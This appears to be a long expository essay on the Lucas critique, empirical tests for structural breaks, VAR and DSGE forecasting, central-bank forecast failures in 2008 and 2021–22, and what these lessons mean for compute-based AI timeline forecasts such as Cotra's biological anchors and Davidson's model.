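| Year | Inflation (per cent) | Unemployment (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 1969 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 1973 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 1975 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| 1979 | 11.3 | 5.8 |
| 1980 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

Between 1965 and 1969, the economy moved along the curve much as the models predicted. After that, inflation and unemployment were often high together, which became known as stagflation.

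Lucas and Sargent gave the verdict that most economists remember in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1979), which they first presented at a Boston Fed conference in June 1978. They recalled that Keynesian policy in the 1960s had seemed as free of ideological difficulty as applied chemistry. They called the predictions that followed from it "wildly incorrect" and concluded that the existing models were of no value in guiding policy and that none of the repairs then under way would help.

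The figures alone do not support such a strong conclusion. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, and an oil shock can raise inflation and unemployment at the same time even if nobody changes their expectations of policy. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues) describes how Keynesian economists in the 1970s and 1980s rejected the critique as a general principle, tested whether their equations had shifted with policy, and looked elsewhere for the causes of stagflation.

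Solow, who gave the closing assessment at the 1978 conference, wanted to repair the models. He put much of the blame for the decade's inflation on oil and food prices, which a modeller can add to a price equation without discarding the rest of the model. His 1960 article with Samuelson had already warned that policy over the next few years might shift the Phillips curve.

Simon Wren-Lewis, an Oxford economist, later made a related case in *Mainly for macroeconomists and those interested in macroeconomic thought* (2014). He asked whether Lucas and Sargent's article was mainly about stagflation or about method. If it was about stagflation, he argued, economists already had a remedy in Phillips curves that include expected inflation, and didn't need to replace their whole approach. John Cochrane, who is much more sympathetic to Lucas and Sargent, replied in *Lucas and Sargent revisited* (2014)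 that even the best-known features of the first models to follow their article, such as flexible prices, were not central to their programme.

Suppose the modeller in the worked example adds expected inflation to the equation and sets it equal to last year's inflation. The permanent trade-off disappears, as it should, but the repaired model predicts that bringing inflation down from 6 to 2 per cent always requires a year of 8 per cent unemployment. If the central bank announces the change and people believe it, they will expect 2 per cent at once and unemployment will stay at 6 per cent, so the critique now applies to the rule for expectations.

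*Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* makes a more thorough repair by simulating existing models, including a version of the Fed-MIT-Penn model, on the assumption that people's expectations adjust to each policy as economic theory predicts. In *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), David Glasner suggested an easier option, which is to publish a range of outcomes that reflects how the coefficients might change. He admitted that policymakers would probably pay less attention to such advice. Whether a modeller needs any of these repairs depends on how much the coefficients move, and Lucas and Sargent themselves wrote that this is an empirical question.

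### Did the relationships shift when policy did?

For many years hardly anyone tested whether the Lucas critique held in practice. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, searched every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence supporting the critique. They also ran a superexogeneity test on the demand for money in the UK. In this test, the researcher first establishes that the process behind a policy variable has changed, and then checks whether the equation for people's behaviour changed with it. The UK equation did not change, and Ericsson and Irons cited numerous other studies with the same result.

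That would be damaging if the superexogeneity test could reliably detect a shift. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this with artificial data from a model economy in which policy changes and people respond as Lucas said they would. The critique mattered a good deal in that economy, but the test could not detect it in samples as small as those economists usually have.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable*, tested the Lucas critique using a real change in policy. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed its operating methods to bring inflation down. Estrella and Fuhrer fitted a rule for the Fed's interest rate to data from 1966 to 1979 and found that its typical error more than doubled afterwards, from 0.77 to 1.85 percentage points. They then tested a small model of the older type, in which inflation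 and output depend only on their own past values, each other and interest rates. If Lucas was right, the model's equations should also have failed after the policy change.

The equations mostly held. When the model was fitted only to the years before the change, its predictions for inflation and output from late 1979 to 1997 had correlations of more than 0.9 with the actual figures. Tests for a break at the known dates of policy changes gave p-values from 0.19 to 0.66. A p-value is the probability of seeing an apparent shift at least this large if nothing had changed, so these results give no good reason to think that the equations changed. Models with explicit expectations, of the kind that economists had built to answer Lucas, failed the same tests. But when Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, the older model failed too, with a p-value of about 0.02 and a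 break in the second quarter of 1983. Their fairly modest conclusion that the older model is "somewhat more stable" than its rivals seems right.

In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) tried to explain why the old equations changed so little when the Fed's behaviour changed so much. He simulated economies in which people look ahead, know the central bank's rule and recognise at once when it changes, so the critique was true by construction. Each simulation had 30 years of quarterly data under one estimated version of the Fed's rule and 30 years under another. He fitted the older type of equation to both halves and applied a Chow test, a standard check for whether coefficients differ between two periods. He did this 5,000 times for each combination of model and rules.

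The test is designed to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. In the median case, it detected the real change only about 6 per cent of the time, and in the best case 15.8 per cent. This is mainly because interest rates have a weak effect on spending in Rudebusch's model, as in most estimates for the US, so a different rule for setting rates doesn't alter people's plans by much. When he roughly doubled that effect, the detection rate in the best case rose to about 45 per cent.

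Rudebusch also judged that the changes in the coefficients were too small to matter economically, which is debatable for some of his results. In one of his models, the coefficients on past inflation add up to 0.90 under one rule and 0.73 under another. Ignoring any feedback from output, a one-off inflation shock of 1 point then adds up over time to about 10 points under the first rule and less than 4 under the second, a difference that would matter to a central bank.

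The more serious objection is that Rudebusch did not simulate the kind of rule the Fed may have followed before 1979. Some estimates suggest that it raised interest rates by less than the rise in inflation. Under such a rule, the real cost of borrowing falls when inflation rises, which pushes inflation up further. Rudebusch's method could not handle such rules, so he adjusted the early ones to make them stable and strengthened the later ones to keep the difference between the two about the same.

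Lubik and Surico (2006) reintroduce the weak policy rule in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*. Under such a rule, many paths for inflation are consistent with what people expect, and the economy is more volatile. In their simulations, switching to a stricter rule cut the volatility of inflation by 67 per cent. An ordinary Chow test assumes that random errors have the same variance before and after the change, so it loses much of its power if the new policy reduces that variance.

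With samples about as long as the real ones, the ordinary test detected the shift in the inflation equation 9 per cent of the time and the shift in the output equation 3 per cent of the time. A version that allowed for the change in the errors raised these figures to 45 and 17 per cent. Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to actual US data for 1960 to 2005. The ordinary test found no break in the inflation or output equations, while the corrected test found breaks in both. They dated the changes to the third quarter of 1980 for the Fed's rule, the second quarter of 1981 for inflation and the second quarter of 1983 for output, the last of which matches the date from Estrella and Fuhrer's search.

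A break soon after a policy change may have other causes, and other things also changed in the early 1980s. This is still the best evidence among these studies that the critique mattered in practice. It suggests that the early failure to find support for Lucas reflected the limits of the tests more than the behavior of the economy. But the effect is clearest for inflation, and it followed perhaps the biggest change in US monetary policy since the war. It also falls far short of the general collapse of the old equations that a reader of Lucas and Sargent might expect.

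### When the critique applies

Most policy decisions are smaller than Volcker's. Leeper and Zha (2003) studied policy changes that people would take to be part of the existing regime. They found that such "modest" interventions can have substantial effects on the economy without significantly changing expectations, so an economist can analyse them with the old coefficients. They judged whether an intervention was modest using a statistic that compares its direct effects with the normal historical range.

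Suppose, as a simplified example, that each quarter the central bank's interest rate departs at random from its usual rule by about a quarter of a percentage point. People learn nothing from one more surprise of that size. Four in the same direction add up to 1 point, while four random surprises would typically add up to half a point because some cancel out. Sixteen in the same direction add up to 4 points, four times the typical total, and by then people would reasonably conclude that the bank had adopted a new rule. Harrison (2014), who applied the approach to announcements about future interest rates, wrote that the estimates are reliable only if the intervention is unlikely to make people revise their beliefs about how policy works.

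The critique therefore applies only when a government changes its regime, people notice, and the behaviour in the equation depends on what they expect. In the Phillips curve example, if inflation is 3 per cent for one year while everyone still expects 2 per cent, unemployment is 5.5 per cent, as the fitted line predicts.

Whether people notice a change in policy depends partly on the government. Lucas accepted that a government can fool people some of the time, but he saw no reason to expect the old equations to work while it does. If it makes a series of unexplained decisions, people will work out the new policy slowly, and nobody can predict how the coefficients will move. Economists have some hope of forecasting the response if the government announces a rule and follows it. Estrella and Fuhrer point out that the old equations will remain stable if people form their expectations out of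 habit and ignore policy.

The last condition varies from one coefficient to another. A temporary tax credit changes when a firm buys machines but has little effect on how fast they wear out. Lucas noted that some coefficients also drift for reasons unrelated to expectations, such as new technology. Takeoff models have a similar mix of coefficients. A new AI policy is unlikely to change how often chips fail, but it could easily change how quickly investors raise their spending.

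## What replaced the large models, and how they met structural breaks

The Lucas critique applies even to an equation that correctly describes how people behaved under the old policy. In *Macroeconomics and Reality*, Sims (1980) doubted that the large models contained many such equations. A model is identified when the data and the modeller's assumptions together determine its parameters. Sims thought the assumptions behind the large models were so implausible that nobody could take seriously the claim that these models were identified.

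Sims proposed a type of model that needs far fewer assumptions. Economists who followed Lucas instead built models with more theory, while the Federal Reserve kept a large model and revised it. The recession of 2008 and the inflation of 2021–22 later tested all three approaches.

### Assumptions that the data could not test

An economist can't learn how coffee drinkers respond to price by plotting sales against prices, because both depend on growers as well as drinkers. The economist needs something that affects only growers, and a frost in Brazil seems ideal because it destroys part of the crop without changing Americans' taste for coffee. Suppose that after a frost the price rises by 10 cents and Americans buy 5 million fewer bags. If the frost affects their purchases only through the price, each extra cent reduces purchases by half a million bags.

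Sims objected that some Americans may read about the frost and stockpile coffee before the price rises. If they stockpile 3 million bags, the higher price must have reduced other purchases by 8 million to produce the same net fall of 5 million, so each one-cent increase actually reduces purchases by 0.8 million bags. The sales figures are the same with or without stockpiling, so the economist's estimate depends on an assumption that can't be tested with those figures.

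The large models needed many assumptions of this kind. The version of the Fed-MIT-Penn model that Sims examined had over 90 exogenous variables, but most of its equations contained no more than six or eight variables. Most of the equations therefore relied on the assumption that dozens of variables had no direct effect on the behaviour being described.

Few of these assumptions were as good as the one about frost. A household decides how much to spend, save and work together, so anything that affects one decision could affect the others. But modellers wrote the equations one at a time and put different variables in each. Sims thought they were relying more on amateur psychology than on economic theory. He also objected to their choice of exogenous variables. They included exports because explaining them would have taken too much work, and government purchases because they were a policy, even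 though governments change their purchases in response to the economy.

Sims still saw uses for the models. Wrongly assuming that a small coefficient is zero can even improve a forecast, because estimating it from limited data may add more error than leaving it out. Some policy questions don't need a structural equation either. If a tax has changed in the past for reasons unrelated to the market, economists can use the reduced form to predict the effect of another change. Sims agreed with Lucas that this does not work for choosing a new policy rule, but he thought officials spent most of their time comparing actions under the rule they already had. The false assumptions did more harm to research, because economists could not use such models to find out which theory of the economy was right.

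### A model with almost no theory

Sims's alternative was a vector autoregression (VAR), which extends the autoregression in Cooper's contest from one variable to several. With four quarters of past data it is

xₜ = A₁xₜ₋₁ + A₂xₜ₋₂ + A₃xₜ₋₃ + A₄xₜ₋₄ + uₜ

Here xₜ lists the variables' values in quarter t, each A is a table of coefficients, and uₜ lists that quarter's surprises. Sims used six variables: money, real GNP, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices. Each table therefore has 36 coefficients, one for each variable's effect on every variable, including itself, and the four tables have 144 in all. Cooley and LeRoy point out in *Atheoretical macroeconometrics* that the modeller uses theory only to choose the variables and the number of past quarters, never to set a coefficient to zero.

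This allowed Sims to test assumptions that earlier modellers had built in. Those modellers often estimated wage and price equations as if wages and prices had no effect on the rest of the economy. His data for the US and West Germany clearly rejected this assumption. He also found that unemployment, the central variable in the Phillips curve, did little to explain wages.

The drawback of a VAR is that it has many coefficients. With 30 variables, each equation would have 120, more than the 108 quarters in Sims's US data. The method therefore works only for small models or with extra restrictions. In a Bayesian VAR, for example, the modeller chooses a starting value for each coefficient and moves away from it only as far as the data justify.

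Using a VAR to study policy also requires theory. A VAR needs far fewer doubtful assumptions than a large model, but its answers about policy depend entirely on those few. Surprises in money and output often occur in the same quarter, for example, and nothing in the equations shows which caused which. Sims handled this by ordering his variables. He let a surprise in money, which came first, affect every other variable at once, while a surprise in import prices, which came last, at first affected only import prices. He admitted that there was no uniquely best way to do this. Kilian (2011) writes in *Structural Vector Autoregressions* that early users often paid too little attention to whether such assumptions identified causal effects.

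### DSGE models, and the large model that the Fed kept

A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model describes how an economy changes over time when random shocks hit it and all its markets affect one another. The model contains households that plan their spending and work over their whole lives, firms that set prices to maximise profits, and a central bank that follows a stated rule for interest rates. The households' plans determine consumption, so the modeller does not directly estimate a consumption equation like Christ's. The modeller works out what households and firms expect by solving the whole model, including the central bank's rule.

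DSGE models were the profession's main answer to Lucas. In such a model, the people in the Phillips curve example would know about the government's new policy and expect 6 per cent inflation, so the policy would have little or no lasting effect on unemployment. The modeller holds fixed only what policy supposedly can't change, such as how patient households are.

Early DSGE models were too simple for forecasting, but in the 2000s Frank Smets and Raf Wouters built a larger one that could compete with VARs. According to Edge and Gürkaynak's *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers* (2010), it uses seven data series and has 36 estimated parameters, 17 of which describe the random shocks rather than anyone's behaviour. It also includes consumption habits and costs of changing investment, which seem necessary to reproduce how slowly the US economy adjusts. These additions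 improve the fit, but they make it harder to argue that the parameters come from theory and will survive a change of policy. Estrella and Fuhrer gave another reason for doubt when they found that models with explicit expectations failed stability tests.

The Federal Reserve stayed with a large model. FRB/US, the successor to the Fed-MIT-Penn model, still has separate estimated equations for different kinds of spending, and the staff have continued to revise it. The biggest change was in how it handles expectations. A user can assume either that people forecast with a small VAR, the kind of model Sims proposed, or that they expect what the model itself predicts, as in Lucas's work.

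In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Fed, reviews the Bank's forecasting and compares it with that of six other central banks. He calls the Fed's FRB/US model "semi-structural", meaning that it uses theory for some relationships and relies more on the data for others. The Bank of Canada's main model is also semi-structural. The central banks of Norway and New Zealand use DSGE models, as does the Bank of England, which previously had a semi-structural one. All seven banks combine their models with a lot of judgement.

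### When an average shifts

A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters or the average of a relationship. Policy changes, new laws, new technologies and political upheavals can all cause one. Clements and Hendry (2010) explain in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* which breaks harm forecasts most. They distinguish a shift in a variable's average from a change in how the variable responds to other variables or to its own past.

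Suppose that inflation has averaged 2 per cent and that half of any departure from this average lasts into the next year. The correct forecasting equation is

next year's inflation = 2 + 0.5 × (this year's inflation − 2)

Now suppose the 0.5 rises to 0.8 while the average stays at 2. When inflation is 3 per cent, the old equation forecasts 2.5 per cent for the next year, but the right forecast is 2.8. When inflation is 1 per cent, it forecasts 1.5, but the right forecast is 1.2. The errors are small and cancel out over time, so a forecaster might not notice the change for years.

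Suppose instead that the 0.5 stays the same but the average rises from 2 to 6. With no other surprises, inflation and the year-ahead forecasts are as follows.

| Year after the shift | Actual inflation | Model's forecast | Model's error | No-change forecast | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5.50 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
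| 4 | 5.75 | 3.75 | 2.00 | 5.50 | 0.25 |

The model's forecast is 2 points too low every year because it keeps predicting that inflation will fall back towards its old average of 2 per cent. The no-change forecast is equally wrong in the first year, because nobody using past data could have foreseen the shift. It then recovers, because last year's inflation already reflects the shift, whatever the cause.

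Clements and Hendry derive a similar result for any model in which variables return to a long-run equilibrium, as they do in most models economists use. In the simplest version of their argument, the model is exactly right until the break, but its forecasts go wrong afterward. Their naive benchmark assumes that each variable will keep growing as fast as it did in the last period, and its forecasts recover after the break.

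This robustness makes the no-change forecast less accurate in quiet times, because it treats last year's random surprises as if they would last. If surprises are typically 1 point in the inflation example, the typical error is about 1.15 points for the no-change forecast and 1 point for the model. The model's disadvantage after a shift helps to explain why naive benchmarks did so well against the large models, and why forecasters relied on add factors. Adding 2 to the model's equation after the first year would have made all the later forecasts in the table correct.

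For policy, however, the change from 0.5 to 0.8 does more harm. After a one-off shock of 1 point, the extra inflation adds up to 2 points with 0.5 and 5 points with 0.8. A central bank that still uses 0.5 will badly underestimate the shock's total effect, even though its forecasts have hardly got worse. The shift in the average from 2 to 6 does not affect this calculation.

One kind of break can cause the other. The forecasting equation above can be written as 1 + 0.5 × this year's inflation. If the 1 stays fixed and the 0.5 rises to 0.8, average inflation rises from 2 to 5 per cent. In *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2023) study such shifts, which can occur whenever a variable's average is not zero.

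### How many relationships are unstable

Sims tested his own VAR for breaks by splitting the US data at 1971. If nothing had changed, a difference as large as the one he found between the two periods would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Most of the difference was in the equation for import prices, and he attributed this to the commodity boom of 1973–74.

In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (1994; journal version 1996), Stock and Watson searched much more broadly for instability. They took 76 monthly US series for 1959–93, including output, jobs, prices and interest rates, and paired each with every other. Each of the 5,700 resulting equations predicted the next value of one series from the past six months of both.

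If all the relationships had been stable, tests at the 10 per cent level would have signalled instability in about 10 per cent of them. One test signalled it in more than 70 per cent, and two others in about 60 per cent. For five of the seven price series, all 75 equations that predicted the series failed at least one test. The estimated break dates clustered around 1974–75 and 1980–81. Oil prices helped to predict only 23 per cent of the other series over the whole period, but 61 per cent of the equations that used them were unstable. This suggests that oil was a useful predictor only in some years.

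The 5,700 equations overlap, so they are not independent evidence. The results also fit poorly with Clements and Hendry's argument, because the tests designed to detect a shift in the average rarely found one. This may be partly because Stock and Watson converted most of their series into monthly changes, which turns a lasting shift in a variable's level into a brief blip. But this can't explain the results for prices, where the monthly change is inflation itself. Instability was clearly common, but shifts in averages may account for less of it than Clements and Hendry's argument suggests.

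Stock and Watson also asked whether forecasters could use the instability. They compared 16 methods on data from 1979 onwards, including some that let the coefficients drift from month to month. In 57 per cent of the pairs of variables, the best forecast came from an equation whose coefficients were either fixed or re-estimated each month on all the data so far. Two-variable models with drifting coefficients were best in only 10 per cent. Re-estimation also protected better against very bad forecasts than the more elaborate methods did. A method that adapts quickly to breaks also adapts to noise, and forecasters usually can't tell the two apart until later.

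### The recession of 2008

Edge and Gürkaynak asked how much weight central banks should give to DSGE models, VARs and human judgement. They compared forecasts that the Fed's staff had made between 1992 and 2004 with those of the Smets–Wouters model and a Bayesian VAR. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the models only the data that the staff had at the time.

The DSGE model's errors were usually about as small as the others', and often smaller. But all the forecasts were poor. Beyond the current quarter, the DSGE model's inflation forecasts explained almost none of the actual variation, and its growth forecasts explained less than 10 per cent. Six quarters ahead, its typical error for inflation was about 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate, so a 95 per cent confidence interval would be 3.6 points wide. A constant forecast, equal to the average over the whole period, did about as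 well as any of the three. (That comparison favours the constant, since nobody knew the average in advance.)

Edge and Gürkaynak think there was little to forecast in those years. The US economy was unusually calm from the mid-1980s until 2007. If a central bank raises interest rates whenever it expects high inflation, it removes the predictable movements in inflation and leaves only the surprises. Even a correct model will then forecast badly, so comparing the models' forecasts could not show which model was right.

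The recession was a harder test. The Fed keeps its staff forecasts secret for about five years, so Edge and Gürkaynak used the Blue Chip survey of about 50 private forecasters instead. They looked at forecasts for the last quarter of 2007, when the recession began; the third quarter of 2008, when Lehman Brothers failed; and the first quarter of 2009. The year-ahead forecasts from the DSGE model, the Bayesian VAR and the survey were similar, and all of them missed the recession and then its severity.

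Most of the DSGE model's year-ahead errors had already been close to or above 1 percentage point at an annual rate. Once the three-year averages included 2008, all the methods had considerably larger errors, and the DSGE model did worse than the survey on both growth and inflation.

As each quarter approached, the private forecasts improved but the models' forecasts did not. The forecasters could use monthly data and policy news, while the models used only data for completed quarters. The DSGE model also had no financial sector, and both models predicted deeply negative interest rates because their equations allowed them. Edge and Gürkaynak expected the next generation of DSGE models to correct these omissions and explain the 2008 recession better. They warned that such a model should be judged on the first business cycle after economists build it.

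### The inflation of 2021–22

The next large failure was in forecasting inflation. Between the start of 2021 and the summer of 2022, oil prices rose by about 150 per cent and UK gas prices by about 520 per cent, while supply chains were still recovering from the pandemic. Bernanke's review gives the typical errors, in percentage points, of central banks' inflation forecasts one year ahead.

| Central bank | Main model | 2015–19 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
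|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | DSGE | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| New Zealand | DSGE | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Norway | DSGE | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Canada | Semi-structural | 0.41 | 3.07 |

The European Central Bank and the Swedish central bank had errors of about 5 points in the later period. Canada's errors were the smallest, but this is little evidence for its type of model, because the shocks differed between countries and every bank used judgement to adjust its forecasts. Private forecasters did no better. Their typical error for UK inflation was 4.67 points, and their errors rose and fell almost exactly with the Bank of England's. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large errors. The numerical example would lead us to expect this, since a simple rule can't predict a shift any better than a model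 can.

The Bank of England's DSGE model, COMPASS, had the same weakness as the model in that example. It fixed long-run inflation expectations at 2 per cent and tended to predict that inflation would return to 2 per cent sooner than it did. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?* argues that the Bank at first thought the inflation would be temporary because it relied too heavily on expectations staying stable.

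But COMPASS can't be blamed entirely, because the staff had already stopped relying on it for much of the forecast. They no longer used it to predict the effects of interest rates, the kind of task DSGE models were meant for. They mainly used it to combine other models' results with human judgement and to make sure the accounting identities held. When policymakers saw that inflation was affecting wages more than the models implied, they adjusted the forecasts by hand, and the staff added these adjustments to those from earlier rounds.

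Some errors came from the policy assumptions behind a conditional forecast, and could have occurred even if every equation in the model was correct. In February 2021, the Bank forecast unemployment on the assumption that the government would let its furlough scheme expire. Most people expected a renewal, but by convention the Bank used only policies the government had already announced. The government renewed the scheme shortly afterwards, and unemployment was lower than the Bank had forecast.

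Bernanke thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable in these years, but he found serious problems in the Bank's software and models, and made 12 recommendations. He advised the Bank to replace COMPASS or thoroughly rebuild it, and to give dedicated staff the time to test and re-estimate its models regularly. He wanted the new framework to model inflation expectations from evidence, without assuming that they stay at 2 per cent in the long run, and to describe finance, housing and energy in detail.

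Bernanke also recommended that the Bank's staff trace the sources of large forecast errors and re-examine any variable whose forecast depends mainly on judgement. Like Lucas, he saw a constant need for corrections as a possible sign that the model is wrong. He urged the Bank to publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast, including some that show the effects of its policy if a key assumption about the economy is false.

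Bernanke left the choice of model to the Bank, but the detail he asked for is closer to that of the older large models than to that of COMPASS. In *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, Hendry and Muellbauer (2024) welcomed the report but criticized the Bank more harshly than he did. They said the report exposed "deep-seated failings" behind its diplomatic language, and they identified a few more.

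### Theory as protection against breaks

Better theory did not prevent forecasts from failing at the breaks of 2008 or 2021–22. A theory can help only with the changes it covers. A DSGE model can in principle handle a new rule for interest rates, because the rule is one of its equations. But the 2008 recession came from the financial system, which the Smets–Wouters model left out, and much of the later inflation came from energy prices and supply chains, which COMPASS did not describe in any detail. Economists can add the cause of the last failure to their models, but this does not help if the next failure has a different cause.

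Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, argues that unexpected shifts in averages also undermine the theory behind DSGE models, which usually assume that people's expectations are right on average. People can't have correct expectations about a shift nobody foresaw, and afterwards they may take years to learn the new average. The objection is strongest just after a large shock, when policymakers most need advice. In a long calm period, the assumption may be close enough to the truth.

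After a structural break, forecasters reduced their errors with less ambitious methods, by reading the latest news, re-estimating their equations or starting from last year's value. A central bank could not use these methods to predict what a new policy will do, so theory is still necessary. But the forecast failures after breaks mean that a takeoff model could correctly describe how automation speeds up AI research and still give a date that is wrong by years, because investment or algorithmic progress had shifted to a new average rate for reasons outside the model.

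## Biological anchors and the compute-centric model: an error in one growth rate

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. Davidson's 2023 model, which built on it, had a median of 2043 for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks. Researchers can't yet check either date, but they can check the yearly growth rates that both forecasts depend on, and one of those rates looks badly wrong. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and later estimates put the figure at about 200 per cent.

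### The computation required

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. The answer depends on how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms and how fast the amount a developer can afford grows.

No one had trained such a system, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. Most of the weight in her forecast is on estimates from this formula:

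training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the system performs in the time it takes to process as much data as a human does in a second. Cotra's central value was 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and K × P^α is the number of learning trials a network of that size needs. The horizon H is the length of a trial, roughly the seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse.

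Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. A network that answers customer-service calls mostly has to learn to write sensible English, so it gets useful feedback on almost every word. But abilities that natural selection shaped over many generations might need trials that last years. Because H multiplies everything else, increasing it from one second to one year raises the requirement about 30 million-fold.

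Cotra used three ranges for H and added three other anchors. Epoch AI gives these medians and weights in a summary of the report.

| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Weight (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5 |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15 |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10 |
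| Neural network, horizon of 1,000 seconds to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30 |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20 |
| Evolution: all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10 |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all of these are too low.

### The computation available

Cotra then projected three trends from 2025 onwards. Computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would double every 2 years, more slowly than between 2020 and 2025, until it reached 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every 2 to 3 years. Together, these trends would increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100.

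Davidson kept Cotra's range of requirements but changed how quickly the world reaches them. In his model, automation speeds up research, and spending keeps rising for longer. These changes account for most of the ten-year gap between the two medians.

Spending rises faster in Davidson's model once AI can automate enough tasks for investors to "wake up". Hardware research then grows by 17 per cent a year, up from about 4 per cent, and human labour in software research grows by 25 per cent, up from 20 per cent. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips also roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson based the rates on semiconductor sales, wartime munitions production, and US defence and space research after the Second World War. He did not model what wakes investors up, which could be revenue or an impressive demonstration.

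### What the growth rates turned out to be

In his February 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten compared these assumptions with data from Epoch. He drew on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model. The first three rows of the table show growth per year.

| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
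| Physical compute in the largest training run | 2.8-fold (implied) | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to grow by 12 orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |

Alexander estimates that the forecasts had to cover roughly twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, that takes about 22 years. At 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders, it takes about 12. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 13 years, so that rate accounts for most of the difference. The error also compounds, so after five years effective compute at the higher growth rate is about 230 times what it would be at the lower one.

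Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on two other assumptions, spending and the price of computation. Both had ignored the length of training runs, which have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

Crox instead has effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's model and about 12-fold in reality. His 12 combines the same 3-fold algorithmic progress with 4-fold growth in physical compute, rather than 3.6-fold. The assumed rates differ because Davidson's model has no single growth rate. In his report, effective compute grows about 5-fold a year just after investors wake up to AI's potential, and about 2.5-fold once the largest run can't use a bigger share of the world's chips. Crox's 2.5 comes from the initial settings of the online version, and Alexander's 3.6 lies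 between the two rates in the report. At Crox's rates, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years in the model and 11 in reality.

Crox changed two inputs to Davidson's model, but Alexander attributes the new date of 2030 to Epoch's numbers alone. The model's online version started from about 2040, and Epoch's growth rates moved that only to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. On Davidson's curve, that lowers the requirement for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. The two changes together gave late 2028. Crox then set out three scenarios, two of which allow for growth to slow down, with dates that run from 2026 to 2035 and average about 2030.

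Good data support the correction to the growth rates, but it accounts for only about half of the move to 2030. The other half depends on the 2.5 per cent figure, which Crox admitted was hard to ground in evidence. He thought anything from 1 to 10 per cent was plausible.

### One study of image recognition

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They counted the operations needed to train later neural networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that had set a new standard for recognising photographs in 2012. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. That is about 1.7-fold progress a year, already well above the 1.3 in the forecasts.

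Cotra had deliberately slowed the rate. Researchers could work directly on recognising photographs, but nobody had trained a transformative system, so progress towards one would have to come indirectly. She also thought it might require advances on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. These arguments were reasonable, but she had little evidence about how large the adjustment should be. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, and she had spent less time on this than on any other main component of the model. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the report, she said she had concentrated on the structure and that many inputs "aren't pinned down well".

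If Cotra had used 1.7-fold without adjusting it, the 22 years would have been 18. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about four of the nine years that the algorithmic error added, and the choice of AlexNet as a guide accounts for the other five.

Hernandez and Brown's paper also contained a figure that would have suited her forecast better. For machine translation, the computation needed to match a 2014 system had fallen 61-fold in three years, or about 4-fold a year. Choosing that figure in 2020 would have been bold, because it compares only two systems. But language tasks turned out to be a better guide to the most advanced AI than image classification. Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold and is slower on easy tasks like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

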